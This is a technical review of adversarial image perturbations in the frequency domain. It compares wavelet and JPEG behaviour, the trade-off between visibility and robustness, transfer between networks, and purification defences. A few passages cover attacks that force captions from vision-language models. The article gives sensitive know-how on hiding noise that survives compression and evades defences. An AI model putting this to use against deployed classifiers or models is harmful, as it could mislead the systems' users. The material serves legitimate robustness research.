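Many researchers have assumed that ordinary attacks already put their noise in fine detail. *Trans-defense* supports this assumption with wavelet measurements, but only on CIFAR-10 and two datasets of 28×28-pixel greyscale images. If the assumption holds, restricting an attack to fine detail should weaken it only slightly.

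Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021, *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*) argue that the view of adversarial noise as mainly fine detail is a misconception that comes from relying on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD against ResNet-18 networks and measured how strongly the top class's score responded to each frequency in the noise. The response was concentrated in high frequencies (fine detail) for CIFAR-10, but in low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and its smaller version, Tiny ImageNet. They also trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest frequencies removed. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

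Maiya and colleagues attribute the difference to the dataset because VGG-16 gave the same pattern as ResNet-18, but both models are CNNs. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that sensitivity also depends on the architecture and training method. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that both the dataset and the model shape the noise. There is good evidence that adversarial noise is not always high-frequency, but not that the dataset is the only cause.

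Some of the disagreement is about measurement. For example, an attack might add noise of strength 5 to every Haar coefficient of a picture whose coefficients typically have strength 100 in the coarse version and 5 in the detail.

| Measure of the noise | Coarse version (LL) | Detail (LH, HL and HH) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength per coefficient | 5 | 5 |
| Share of total energy | 25% | 75% |
| Strength relative to the picture | 5% | 100% |

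Yin and colleagues describe PGD noise against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network as uniform across frequencies, but more concentrated in the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, than natural images are. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) rescales each noise spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so the spectra can be compared in shape but not in overall strength.

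The attack method also affects the spectrum. The sign step in FGSM and PGD turns a smooth wave into a square wave that alternates between +ε and −ε. About 19% of the square wave's energy is at frequencies above that of the original wave. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their "low-frequency" L_infinity attacks therefore contain some fine noise. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) instead adjusts the inputs of an image generator, which produces much coarser noise than attacks on pixels do.

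### A third answer from wavelet packets

Zhang and colleagues (2024) place the noise in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. They use wavelet packets, which split every band, including the detail bands, into averages (a) and differences (d). Two rounds of splitting give four bands, and three rounds give eight.

Repeated splitting puts the bands in a confusing order. The finest possible pattern in a row of pixels alternates between +1 and −1. The Haar transform turns this row into averages of 0 and differences of 1.41. Because the differences are identical, splitting them again gives nonzero averages and differences of 0. The finest pattern therefore ends up in the band made by taking differences and then averages, even though "the low part of the high band" sounds like a middle frequency.

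Zhang and colleagues interpret their label "da" as the differences within the averages. Their figures fit the opposite order much better, with differences taken first. The whole detail band has an average cosine similarity of 0.783 between original and altered pictures. On the researchers' reading, its two parts have similarities of 0.927 and 0.823, both higher than the whole. On the other reading, the parts have 0.823 and 0.676, one on each side of it, and the four bands fall into a simple sequence:

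| Band | Frequency | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, then averages | Coarsest | 0.999 |
| Averages, then differences | Medium-coarse | 0.927 |
| Differences, then differences | Medium-fine | 0.823 |
| Differences, then averages | Finest | 0.676 |

The eight bands of the third round also fall steadily from coarsest to finest when read this way. The surprising result is probably a labelling mistake. The noise is still largest, relative to the picture, at the finest frequencies, but noise spread evenly across frequencies would produce the same result.

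### Removing bands from the noise

Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested which wavelet subbands make adversarial noise effective. They computed PGD noise for ImageNet photographs, deleted some of its subbands, and added the rest to the clean photographs. ResNet-152 classified about 79% of the clean photographs correctly, and almost none with the full noise added.

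| Subbands deleted from the noise | Accuracy, budget 1/255 | Accuracy, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 18% | 2% |
| LH | 2% | 0% |
| HL | 2% | 0% |
| HH | 1% | 0% |
| LL, LH and HL | 72% | 70% |

The noise also kept much of its effect when all three detail subbands were deleted and LL was kept. Most of the accuracy returned only when both the coarse and the fine noise were deleted. The researchers conclude that a defence has to treat several bands at once.

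WaveTransform's attack on HH made a CIFAR-10 network mislabel most pictures, so HH noise can do more harm than the last row, where only HH remained, might suggest. The two experiments used different pictures and networks, and they also produced the noise differently. WaveTransform computed its noise to work through HH, while Niu and colleagues kept only the HH part of the noise from an attack that could use every band.

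Adversarial noise is also highly redundant. When Niu and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of the FGSM noise with a budget of 8/255, accuracy rose only from 11% to 17%. Because of this redundancy, a band may matter even if deleting it has little effect.

### The cheapest band at equal visibility

An attack confined to one frequency band can succeed even if an unconstrained attack would hardly use that band. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD attacks on vision-language models to either low or high frequencies. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the low-frequency attacks succeeded 79% of the time and the high-frequency attacks 82%. The success of an attack on fine detail is therefore not evidence that models are especially vulnerable there.

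The band with the most noise is not necessarily the best one to attack. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own attack on single bands of CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 95.5% of the time in the coarsest band, which FGSM and PGD had disturbed least in relative terms, and 63.7% of the time in the band they had disturbed most. The attack on the coarsest band also had a smaller L_2 norm, 1.79 against 2.20.

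The argument for texture depends on holding visibility constant, and none of these comparisons does so. By the thresholds from Watson's group, an attacker can hide about 4.9 times as much noise in HH as in LL on plain grey at normal desktop distance. Noise in HH is therefore less visible for the same effect on the classifier, unless the classifier is more than 4.9 times as sensitive to noise in LL. This ratio falls to about 3.7 at 200% zoom and 2.8 at 400%.

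Ordinary CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 probably fall below that limit, because WaveTransform did well in HH with the same pixel budget as in LL. Transformers and networks trained on larger photographs may be closer to it. Adversarial training could push a network past it, since Maiya and colleagues found that coarse noise worked better than fine noise against their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. To test this, researchers would need to measure the weakest noise in each subband that changes the label and divide it by that subband's visibility threshold.

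## Imperceptibility against survival under compression, defences and transfer

Hiding noise in fine detail works best when the classifier receives exactly the file that the attacker made. In practice, websites shrink and compress pictures, which removes fine noise first because people barely notice the loss. Some classifiers also have defences such as adversarial training, which makes fine noise less effective. Attackers often have to compute the noise on a different network from the one they want to fool, and this usually weakens it.

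### Halving the picture

The conflict is clearest when someone shrinks a picture to half its width and height. The simplest method replaces each 2-by-2 block of pixels with one pixel of the block's average brightness, and SSAH's wavelet penalty discourages changes to exactly those averages. Suppose an attack obeys the penalty completely and changes the pixels a, b, c and d of a block by δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and δ₄. The average stays the same, so

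δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ = 0

and the pixel that replaces the block is

(a + δ₁ + b + δ₂ + c + δ₃ + d + δ₄) / 4 = (a + b + c + d) / 4

Halving an image by averaging each 2×2 block into one pixel removes a checkerboard perturbation, because the added and subtracted grey levels cancel within each block. The halved adversarial image is therefore identical to the halved original, and any classifier gives both the same label. A stronger checkerboard doesn't help, because ±40 grey levels average out as completely as ±4.

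SSAH only discourages changes to the block averages, but on ImageNet it comes close to this limit. LF is the length of those changes, and dividing it by the L_2 norm gives the share of the noise's strength that remains after halving.

| Attack | L_2 | LF | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.51 | 0.67 | 44% |
| SSAH without the wavelet penalty | 2.34 | 1.05 | 45% |
| SSAH | 1.81 | 0.06 | 3% |

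Independent random noise would keep 50%. For 224-pixel images, SSAH's remaining noise is typically about 0.04 grey levels per value, most of which would disappear when the software rounds to whole levels.

Luo and colleagues report that SSAH's images withstand bit-depth reduction, which rounds each pixel to a smaller set of brightness levels. This is a much easier test for SSAH than shrinking the image, because rounding treats each pixel separately and doesn't selectively remove fine detail.

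The result for halving also depends on how the noise lines up with the blocks. In a row with the changes +4, −4, −4, +4, +4, −4, −4, +4, averaging the pixels in pairs cancels every change. Cropping one column from the left first makes the pairs −4, −4 and +4, +4, so the stripes survive at full strength. A one-pixel checkerboard disappears either way, because every 2-by-2 square of it averages to zero.

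### What JPEG keeps

JPEG applies a similar filter more gradually. It rounds the strength of each frequency in an 8-by-8 block to a multiple of an entry in a quantization table, as AdvDrop does. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the entry is 16 for the constant term, which stores the block's average, and 99 for the highest frequency. The table below applies this rounding to a plain patch of sky.

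| Change to the sky | Strength of the main coefficient | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 4 levels brighter | 32 | 32 |
| One-pixel checkerboard of ±4 | 26 | 0 |
| One-pixel checkerboard of ±8 | 53 | 99 |

The first two changes have the same L_2 and L_infinity norms, but JPEG keeps one and erases the other. The third is just above the halfway mark of 49.5, so rounding nearly doubles it.

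At JPEG quality 50, a checkerboard on plain sky therefore needs an amplitude of about 7.5 levels to survive. By the formula from Watson's group, people start to see it at about 7 levels at 200% zoom and 21 levels at normal desktop distance. JPEG thus discards roughly what a viewer at 200% zoom would miss. At normal distance, fine noise between about 7.5 and 21 levels survives compression and stays invisible, but almost all of that range is above an attacker's usual budget of 8 levels. At quality 75 the table entries are half as large, so a checkerboard of about 4 levels survives.

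The same noise survives compression better in texture than in the sky. Suppose the highest-frequency coefficient in a gravel path varies from block to block with a standard deviation of 20. Adding 26 to it then changes the rounded value by 99 in about one block in eight, so some of the noise survives, but only in patches. Compression therefore affects noise placed in texture differently from noise placed in fine detail, although papers often treat the two as one idea.

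Colour noise survives compression less well. Many JPEG encoders halve the resolution of the colour channels before compressing them, which removes any colour pattern that averages to zero over each block of merged pixels.

In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each frequency's strength remains after compression at quality 50. The constant term kept about 95% or more, while the highest frequencies kept only 15–20%. For the lowest frequencies above the constant term, the paper reports 80–90% in one place and at least 95% in another.

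### Widening the gap

One way to make an adversarial image more durable is to push it further past the point where the label changes. The 2018 attack by Luo and colleagues does this by maximising

Gap = P_t − max(P_i), for i ≠ t

where P_t is the target class's score and the second term is the highest other score. Processing shifts all the scores a little, and the false label survives as long as the shift is smaller than the gap.

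To test this, the researchers took CIFAR-10 images that already fooled their network, processed them, and counted how many kept the target label. After JPEG compression, 76% of their images kept it, against 52.3% for an iterative version of FGSM. Their attack also did best after blurring and after changes to brightness and contrast. The next table shows the results for added random noise. L-BFGS is the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues, and JSMA changes a few pixels by large amounts.

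| SD of added noise, in grey levels | Luo and colleagues | JSMA | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 98.5% | 98.25% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| 38 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 62.6% | 64% |
| 64 | 62% | 33.2% | 28.6% | 21.5% |

All four attacks had the same visibility limit, 70 on the researchers' distance measure, which divides each change by the local standard deviation. This favours the researchers' own attack. In a picture that is half plain wall, with a standard deviation of 1 grey level, and half gravel, with one of 20, an attack that puts all its noise in the gravel can make changes totalling 1,400 levels before it reaches 70, while an attack that spreads its noise evenly reaches 70 at a total of about 133.

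The first attack is allowed ten times as much noise, and texture doesn't hide noise well enough to make up for that. Under Legge and Foley's masking rule, the gravel raises the visibility threshold by a factor of about 6.4 at most, not 20. With the changes weighted by that factor, the gravel noise is nearly three times as conspicuous as the evenly spread noise. The better survival rates may therefore come partly from stronger and more visible noise.

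The survival rate also excludes images that never fooled the network. JSMA needed an average distance of 92.25 just to reach the target label on CIFAR-10, so under a limit of 70 it probably succeeded only on the easier images. The 2018 attack needed 51.98 on average, which left it room under the limit to widen the gap.

JSMA's results show the same trade-off between imperceptibility and robustness to noise. Luo and colleagues found its changes the easiest to see, yet it came second in most of the noise tests. They suggest that large changes to a few pixels withstand added noise better than small changes everywhere. It would also be useful to compare the Carlini-Wagner attack with a high κ, which also requires a margin over the other classes but doesn't use local contrast.

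### Moving the noise to coarser frequencies

Fardin and colleagues keep the usual pixel budget but move the noise to the low and middle frequencies that JPEG preserves. They aim to protect portraits from DreamBooth, a method that teaches an image generator a person's face from a few photographs. They do this by repeatedly passing the picture through a simulated JPEG encoder while computing the noise, gradually lowering the quality from 95 to 50. The survival score, which combines how well the noise keeps its direction and its strength, rose from about 35% to 91.3%.

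The paper describes the result as invisible because its PSNR, 32.7 decibels, is above a common threshold of 28. But PSNR doesn't depend on whether noise is coarse or fine. The average change was 5.35 grey levels, and the visibility thresholds from Watson's group for noise at 4 cycles per degree on plain grey are between 1.0 and 2.8. People would probably see much of this noise on a smooth cheek or a plain backdrop.

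Fardin and colleagues compare their method with PhotoGuard, an earlier form of protection, at nearly equal PSNR. They measure how badly the generator reconstructs each protected picture, so a higher loss suggests better protection. Their method had the higher loss at all nine JPEG qualities:

| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.481 |
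| 75 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.303 |
| 60 | 0.156 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.339 |

The lead was largest at quality 100, where compression removes the least, so surviving compression better can't explain all of it. The figures are also noisy. The test used four faces, and at five of the nine qualities PhotoGuard's pictures had a lower loss than unprotected ones. Fardin and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet tested whether DreamBooth fails on the protected faces.

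IFAP, which gives the noise the same spectrum as the image, should survive compression for a similar reason. In the earlier example with three frequencies, reshaping the noise raised the coarse wave's share of its energy from 7% to 96%. Doshisha University says the noise resists compression and blurring because it blends well into the picture's textures. The simpler explanation is that most of a photograph's energy is in coarse waves, so the same is true of noise with the same spectrum. The university gives no survival rates or viewer tests, so its account doesn't show that IFAP survives better at equal visibility.

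A compromise is to perturb all frequencies at once. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* builds a single perturbation for many images and limits each frequency band by its just-noticeable difference. Its fooling rate was about 10% higher than that of an ordinary universal perturbation, and the noise was about as visible in the paper's own visual comparison. JPEG compression would remove much of the high-frequency noise. Most of the low-frequency noise would survive, but it has to be weak to stay hidden, so it might not fool the classifier alone.

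### Adversarially trained classifiers

An adversarially trained classifier receives fine noise intact but responds to it less. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that adversarial CIFAR-10 images made for such a network differed from ordinary ones mainly at low frequencies. An attack that avoids low-frequency changes therefore avoids the changes that work best against it.

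In the SSAH paper, Luo and colleagues tested their attack on networks adversarially trained in two ways. Feature-scattering training makes adversarial images without using labels, by pushing their features inside the network away from those of the originals. TRADES adds a penalty when the network gives different outputs for an image and its altered copy. All attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

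| Attack | Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering, CIFAR-100 | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.98% | 74.11% | 84.92% | 56.94% |
| AdvDrop | 70.26% | 40.83% | 84.42% | 56.37% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 60.60% | 25.04% | 81.24% | 48.51% |
| PerC-AL | 89.80% | 74.00% | 84.70% | 56.90% |
| SSAH | 60.43% | 4.85% | about 78.7% | 49.23% |

SSAH nearly defeated feature scattering on CIFAR-100, so even an attack that mostly avoids coarse changes can break some defences. It lowered accuracy by only 6 to 8 points against TRADES, although it almost always changes an undefended network's predicted label.

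WaveTransform and SSAH appear to attack the same TRADES network, since both papers report 84.92% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. With the same pixel budget, WaveTransform lowers accuracy to 62.73%, a drop of 22 points against SSAH's 6. Some of the difference is probably due to WaveTransform's freedom to alter the coarse subband. But SSAH also stops changing the image once the features have moved far enough, and it usually leaves much of its budget unused. Running SSAH on TRADES with and without the wavelet penalty would separate these causes.

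Attacks on pixels seem to lower accuracy more than WaveTransform does. Anshumaan et al. used WaveTransform on a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues and lowered its accuracy from 87.03% to 60.81%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues lowered the accuracy of their own similar network from 87.3% to 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD at the same budget. If WaveTransform attacked all four subbands, it could in principle have produced the same perturbations as PGD.

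The attack's large steps may have limited its performance. With all four subbands active, one step of 0.05 can move a pixel by 0.05 or 0.1, but the whole budget is 0.031. Many pixels then jump from one limit to the other instead of settling at the best value. This matters little on an undefended network, where almost any strong perturbation works.

WaveTransform did better against a frequency-based defence proposed by Wang and colleagues, which smooths the filters in a network's early layers so that the network responds less to fine noise. The defence lowered the network's accuracy under the attack on HH from 13.77% to 10.05%, although smoothing should weaken that attack most. It also lowered accuracy under the attack on all four subbands, from 0.16% to 0.11%, but raised accuracy under PGD by 30%.

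Anshumaan et al. take this as a sign of WaveTransform's resilience. Wavelets are unlikely to explain the result, because the attack on all four subbands can produce the same perturbations as PGD. A difference in how the researchers ran the two attacks seems more likely.

### Networks the attacker has not seen

Transfer poses a similar problem, because two networks may use different fine details to recognize the same object. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* observes that an attack can come to depend on particular spectral patterns, which makes it less effective on other networks.

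WaveTransform's images transfer fairly well between two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Images computed on either network roughly halved the other's accuracy, from about 94%, but left the network they were computed on with almost no correct answers. Coarse noise transferred better than fine noise, and combining them worked best. Anshumaan et al. suggest that different networks learn similar high-level features, which depend more on coarse information.

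SSAH loses much more. Luo and colleagues altered 200 ImageNet photographs using ResNet-152 and sent them to three commercial image-recognition services.

| Service | SSAH | Carlini-Wagner | AdvDrop | PerC-AL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 18.70% | 13.82% | 16.26% | 15.45% |
| Tencent Cloud | 37.98% | 21.71% | 15.83% | 18.61% |
| Baidu AI Cloud | 36.63% | 27.72% | 17.82% | 18.81% |

SSAH had the highest success rate on each service, but these rates were far below the 98% it reached on a network the attacker could inspect. Its lead over AdvDrop on Azure was also very small. The percentages are consistent with totals of only about 100 to 130 photographs per service, perhaps those the service had labelled correctly, which would make the lead three photographs.

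SSAH attacks features instead of labels, so the two networks don't need to share a set of classes. In a harder test, the researchers computed the noise on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and used it against ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 10/255. It succeeded 17% to 19% of the time, compared with 9% to 10% for random noise. Attacking features may explain why SSAH transfers better than the other attacks. The paper has no transfer results without the wavelet penalty, so the penalty could be helping or hurting transfer.

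### Coarse noise

If fine noise fails on defended and unseen networks, an attacker can try coarse noise instead. Luo and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, for the strength of coarse noise against defended models. However, they chose fine detail because they wanted an attack that people wouldn't notice.

*Latent Transfer Attack*, from 2026, takes the opposite approach. It uses the image generator Stable Diffusion's encoder to turn a photograph into a compact code, adjusts the code, and uses the generator's decoder to turn the result back into a picture. Small changes in the code tend to become smooth, coarse changes in the picture. The attack also averages over random resizing and cropping, so the noise doesn't depend on one exact size or position.

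The paper reports success rates and a viewer study for four attacks. The researchers computed the noise on ResNet-50 and tested it on nine networks, including ResNet-50, and against DiffPure, a defence that first cleans each picture with a diffusion model. In the viewer study, eight people saw one picture at a time and judged whether it was original or modified.

| Attack | Average success on nine networks | Success against DiffPure | Pictures judged original |
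|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 83.4% | 21.9% | 11.5% |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 35.5% | 57.0% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9% | 63.9% | 19.0% |

Viewers judged 91.5% of untouched pictures to be original, so they clearly noticed the changes from Latent Transfer Attack. They noticed those from GI-FGSM just as often, but Latent Transfer Attack's coarser noise did far better on other networks and against the defence. This comparison comes closer than the others to holding visibility fixed by a neutral measure, because people judged the visibility.

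The same table also shows that the trade-off isn't strict, since some attacks are both less perceptible and more likely to survive than others. DiffAttack and GI-FGSM had similar success on the nine networks, but viewers accepted DiffAttack's images three times as often, and DiffAttack also did better against DiffPure.

These figures are rough because there were only eight viewers, and the attacks differ in more than the coarseness of their noise. Latent Transfer Attack also exceeds its stated budget of 16/255, because it penalizes larger changes but doesn't prevent them. Its pictures have an average PSNR of 22.3 decibels, while noise within that budget would give at least 24.0. Part of the damage comes from the generator. Encoding and decoding a picture without any attack lowers the PSNR to 26.0, so viewers may sometimes have noticed the generator's errors instead of the adversarial noise.

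Further experiments on the same attack show more directly that, even among mostly coarse perturbations, the less visible ones transfer less well. Every ten steps, the attack smooths the changes to the code, which removes small artefacts. Without this smoothing, the average success rate rises from 89.9% to 98.2%, but PSNR drops to 19.8 and LPIPS worsens from 0.235 to 0.381. Running the attack for longer also raises the success rate and damages the picture more.

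### Detecting and cleaning fine noise

A program may still detect noise that people can't see. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) found that adversarial noise left strong, well-localized signals in an image's spectrum, even where the changes looked scattered in the picture. Simple statistical classifiers could learn to flag altered images from their spectra. An attack confined to a few fine bands may be especially easy to detect this way. IFAP uses a matching spectrum partly to avoid such detection.

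Other defences try to remove the noise before classification. *Trans-defense*, from 2025, trains a network to restore the fine detail instead of deleting it. The network receives the picture and its wavelet detail at three scales, combines them, and outputs a cleaned copy. *Trans-defense* then retrains the classifier on cleaned images so that it adapts to any remaining flaws.

On CIFAR-10, this defence raised ResNet-34's accuracy under four common attacks (FGSM, PGD and two closely related methods) from as low as 1.3% to between 83.3% and 84.1%. Without the defence, accuracy on unaltered images was 92.1%. When the classifier was not retrained, accuracy under attack was 8 to 15 points lower, so the denoiser alone doesn't account for the result. The paper reports no test with an attack designed against the denoiser and classifier together.

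Diffusion models are a more powerful way to clean an image. DiffPure and similar methods add random noise to drown out the adversarial perturbation, then use the model to remove both step by step, which also damages the picture. FreqPure, the method in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, limits the damage. At each step, it copies the strength of the coarse waves from the attacked image and keeps their positions close to those in that image, while the diffusion model rebuilds the fine detail.

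With FreqPure, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 92.19% accurate on untouched images and, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 77.35% accurate under AutoAttack and 59.39% under PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so the higher accuracy under it suggests that it didn't work properly against this defence. The FreqPure paper acknowledges that computing accurate gradients through such a defence is slow and difficult, which makes the defence hard to evaluate.

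Other work shows that early evaluations of diffusion cleaning overstated its robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two re-evaluations that put accuracy under attack at about 46%, well below the original claims. When researchers also controlled the random noise that the defence adds, accuracy fell to 16.8%. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weakened version of the defence with nine diffusion steps. Only 14.1% of the images that the classifier initially labelled correctly kept the right label throughout 100 rounds of PGD.

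Some of the early success therefore came from attacks being hard to compute, and they are becoming easier to compute. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients through the whole cleaning process without using more memory for each extra step. Simpler filters never had much of this protection. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG change an ordinary picture so little that an attacker can use rough gradients that ignore the filter. It also found that cleaning methods rarely restore the original image and more often smooth the noise into a weaker form.

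Newer defences may be more robust. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the defence and its random settings, up from a previous best of 39.16%. The attack still uses approximate gradients, so a stronger one could lower this accuracy.

Defences that rely on the coarse part of an image also have a weakness that testers will miss, even with better gradients, if their attack puts most of its noise in fine detail. FreqPure keeps the coarse, low-frequency components because common attacks damage them least. An attack with mostly coarse noise would change the part that FreqPure preserves, although people would also see those changes more easily.

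## How the trade-off varies from image to image

Papers usually average success rates and visibility scores over hundreds or thousands of images, but the same constraint can work well on one image and badly on another. The outcome for each image depends on its visibility limit, which is the strongest noise that viewers miss, and its required strength, which is the weakest noise that meets the constraint and changes the label. An attack can succeed unseen only if the required strength is within the visibility limit.

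Texture raises the visibility limit, the strength at which a perturbation becomes noticeable. The strength required to change the classifier's label depends partly on how close the image is to the decision boundary and on whether the permitted changes can reach that boundary. The figures below, in grey levels, are invented for illustration.

| Picture | Visibility limit | Required strength | Result |
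|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on gravel, far from the boundary | 12 | 6 | Invisible attack |
| Boat on a calm sea, far from the boundary | 3 | 6 | Visible attack |
| Boat on a calm sea, near the boundary | 3 | 2 | Invisible attack |
| Cup on pure white, with flat areas off limits | 3 | None is enough | No attack |

### One budget for a plain and a textured picture

In the noise-tolerance tests of their 2018 attack, Luo and colleagues divided each change by the local standard deviation and limited the total to 70 for every CIFAR-10 picture, whatever its texture.

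A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Suppose that 90% of them belong to a plain wall with an SD of 1 grey level and 10% to gravel with an SD of 20. Changing every value by δ levels then gives a distance of

δ × 3,072 × (0.9/1 + 0.1/20) = 2,780 δ

and a limit of 70 allows a δ of 0.025 levels. If the picture is 90% gravel and 10% wall, the distance is 445 δ and the limit allows 0.157 levels, about six times as much. With the factor of 6.4 from Legge and Foley's masking rule in place of 20, the difference between the pictures falls to about 3.8 times.

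Both uniform changes are far below one grey level and would disappear when the software saved the file. The attack works under this limit because it can put all its changes, up to a total of 1,400 levels, into the gravel of either picture, which comes to 4.6 levels per gravel value in the mostly plain picture and 0.5 in the mostly textured one. A small textured patch therefore allows as much total noise as a large one, but the noise in the small patch is stronger, by nine times in this case. The classifier also has to respond to that patch, so gravel in one corner may be of little use if the label depends mainly on a boat in the middle.

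### Texture and the required strength

WaveTransform, which attacks chosen wavelet subbands, cut accuracy to 0.16% on CIFAR-10 but only to 58.36% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Anshumaan et al. suggest that the clothing pictures lack texture and shape information for the attack to exploit. They also note that the Fashion-MNIST classifier was much shallower. It had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, whereas they used a ResNet-50 for both CIFAR-10 and Multi-PIE, a set of face photographs.

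| Subbands attacked | Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy on Multi-PIE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.88% | 99.41% |
| HH only | 80.56% | 0.10% |
| LL only | 59.04% | 0.08% |
| All four | 58.36% | 0.06% |

The results on faces are evidence against the texture explanation, because skin is fairly smooth and the attack still succeeded almost every time. The attack on all four subbands also doesn't need texture to alter, so if a lack of texture protected the clothing pictures, it could only have done so by affecting how the classifier responded.

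The clothing pictures also have only 784 values, about a quarter as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, so small changes add up over fewer values. Many have black backgrounds, and a checkerboard added to pure black loses its dark half because those pixels can't get darker. Training the small network on grey CIFAR-10 pictures, and a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, would help separate these explanations.

Evidence from ImageNet suggests the opposite. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, propose a measure called object texture intensity, where a lower score predicts an easier attack. They apply a Sobel edge filter, add up the absolute responses over the main object, and divide by the area of the whole picture. An object that fills 10% of the picture with an average filter response of 40 scores 4, while one that fills 50% with a response of 20 scores 10.

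Liang and colleagues ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by this score and attacked them with noise computed on other networks, at a budget of 10/255. The success rate on the lowest-scoring tenth was 13.39% higher than on randomly chosen photographs, and against adversarially trained classifiers it was 12.24% higher. They explain that a small or faint object gives the classifier less evidence, so the photograph starts closer to the decision boundary.

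The measure of success may exaggerate the effect. It counts every picture that the classifier mislabels after the attack, which would include pictures it already mislabelled. Classifiers probably make more such mistakes on small, faint objects. The score also mixes size with texture, and the object's area alone generally predicted success better than the texture of the whole picture.

If the result holds, texture has two opposing effects. Weaker noise is enough to attack a faint object, but the object also hides that noise less well. The best target for an invisible attack might be a faint object against a busy background, if noise in the background can affect the label.

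The pattern doesn't seem to extend to all models. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 200 photographs and a budget of 16/255 to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that describes pictures in words, produce the caption "A coconut." Object texture intensity had almost no correlation with the attack's loss (−0.050). Texture across the whole picture had a weak correlation with the loss (−0.275), so the attack did slightly better on more textured pictures, but this texture accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the loss.

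The subject of the picture seemed to matter more than its texture. The attack worked on 50% to 67% of pictures in categories such as trucks and trains but on no birds or beds. The test used only 200 pictures, so each category was small, and a different target caption might have changed the ranking of the categories. Texture is therefore a poor guide to how strong the attack must be, unless researchers have checked it on the model they are using.

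### Digits and photographs

Luo and colleagues also write that the distances needed to fool a classifier are larger on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10, but their published averages are larger on CIFAR-10. They attribute the claimed difference to the digits' plain backgrounds and to the digit classifier's higher accuracy, 99.18% against 84.21%.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
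| Luo and colleagues | 44.78 | 51.98 |
| JSMA | 80.34 | 92.25 |

Either the text is wrong or someone swapped the labels. The totals aren't directly comparable anyway, because an MNIST picture has 784 values and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. Dividing by these numbers gives 0.057 per value for MNIST and 0.017 for CIFAR-10, which would fit the text. But the attack changes only some of the values, so dividing by all of them may not be the right correction. The MNIST average is also unreliable because the formula is undefined in perfectly flat areas, such as the digits' black backgrounds. We therefore can't tell from these figures which dataset is harder to attack invisibly.

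Croce and Hein provide better evidence that a constraint can put the decision boundary out of reach. Their rule forbids changes to flat pixels, which make up most of a digit's background. When their version of PGD could change any 15 pixels by any amount, an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell to 3.6%. When it could change 50 pixels but only within the local limits, accuracy was still 49.2%, so the attack found no way to change the label for about half the digits.

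The corresponding accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 27.6%, even though the limits were tighter, with κ at 0.4 instead of 0.8. Photographs may offer more pixels that the attack can use, but the networks also differed, and the CIFAR-10 attack could change 100 pixels. A failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial image exists, so some of the remaining digits may be vulnerable to a better attack.

### One pattern for every picture

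A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every picture, so the attacker can't concentrate it on the gravel in one photograph and keep it off the sky in another. If viewers miss changes of up to 12 levels on gravel but only 3 on sky, a pattern that has to stay hidden everywhere is limited to 3.

*Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (Deng and Karam, 2020) adapts the pattern to human vision in general instead of to each picture. The method divides the pattern into 8-by-8 blocks and gives each of the 64 cosine waves in a block its own limit. A neural network, the generator, turns a fixed random input into a number between −1 and 1 for every wave in every block. The method multiplies each number by that wave's limit, converts the waves into pixels, and adds the pattern to a batch of training pictures. It then adjusts the generator to raise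 the classifier's loss, and repeats.

Each limit is a visibility threshold t multiplied by a factor λ that depends on the wave's frequency f:

limit = λ · t, with λ = λ_low · (1 − S) + λ_high · S and S = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − f))

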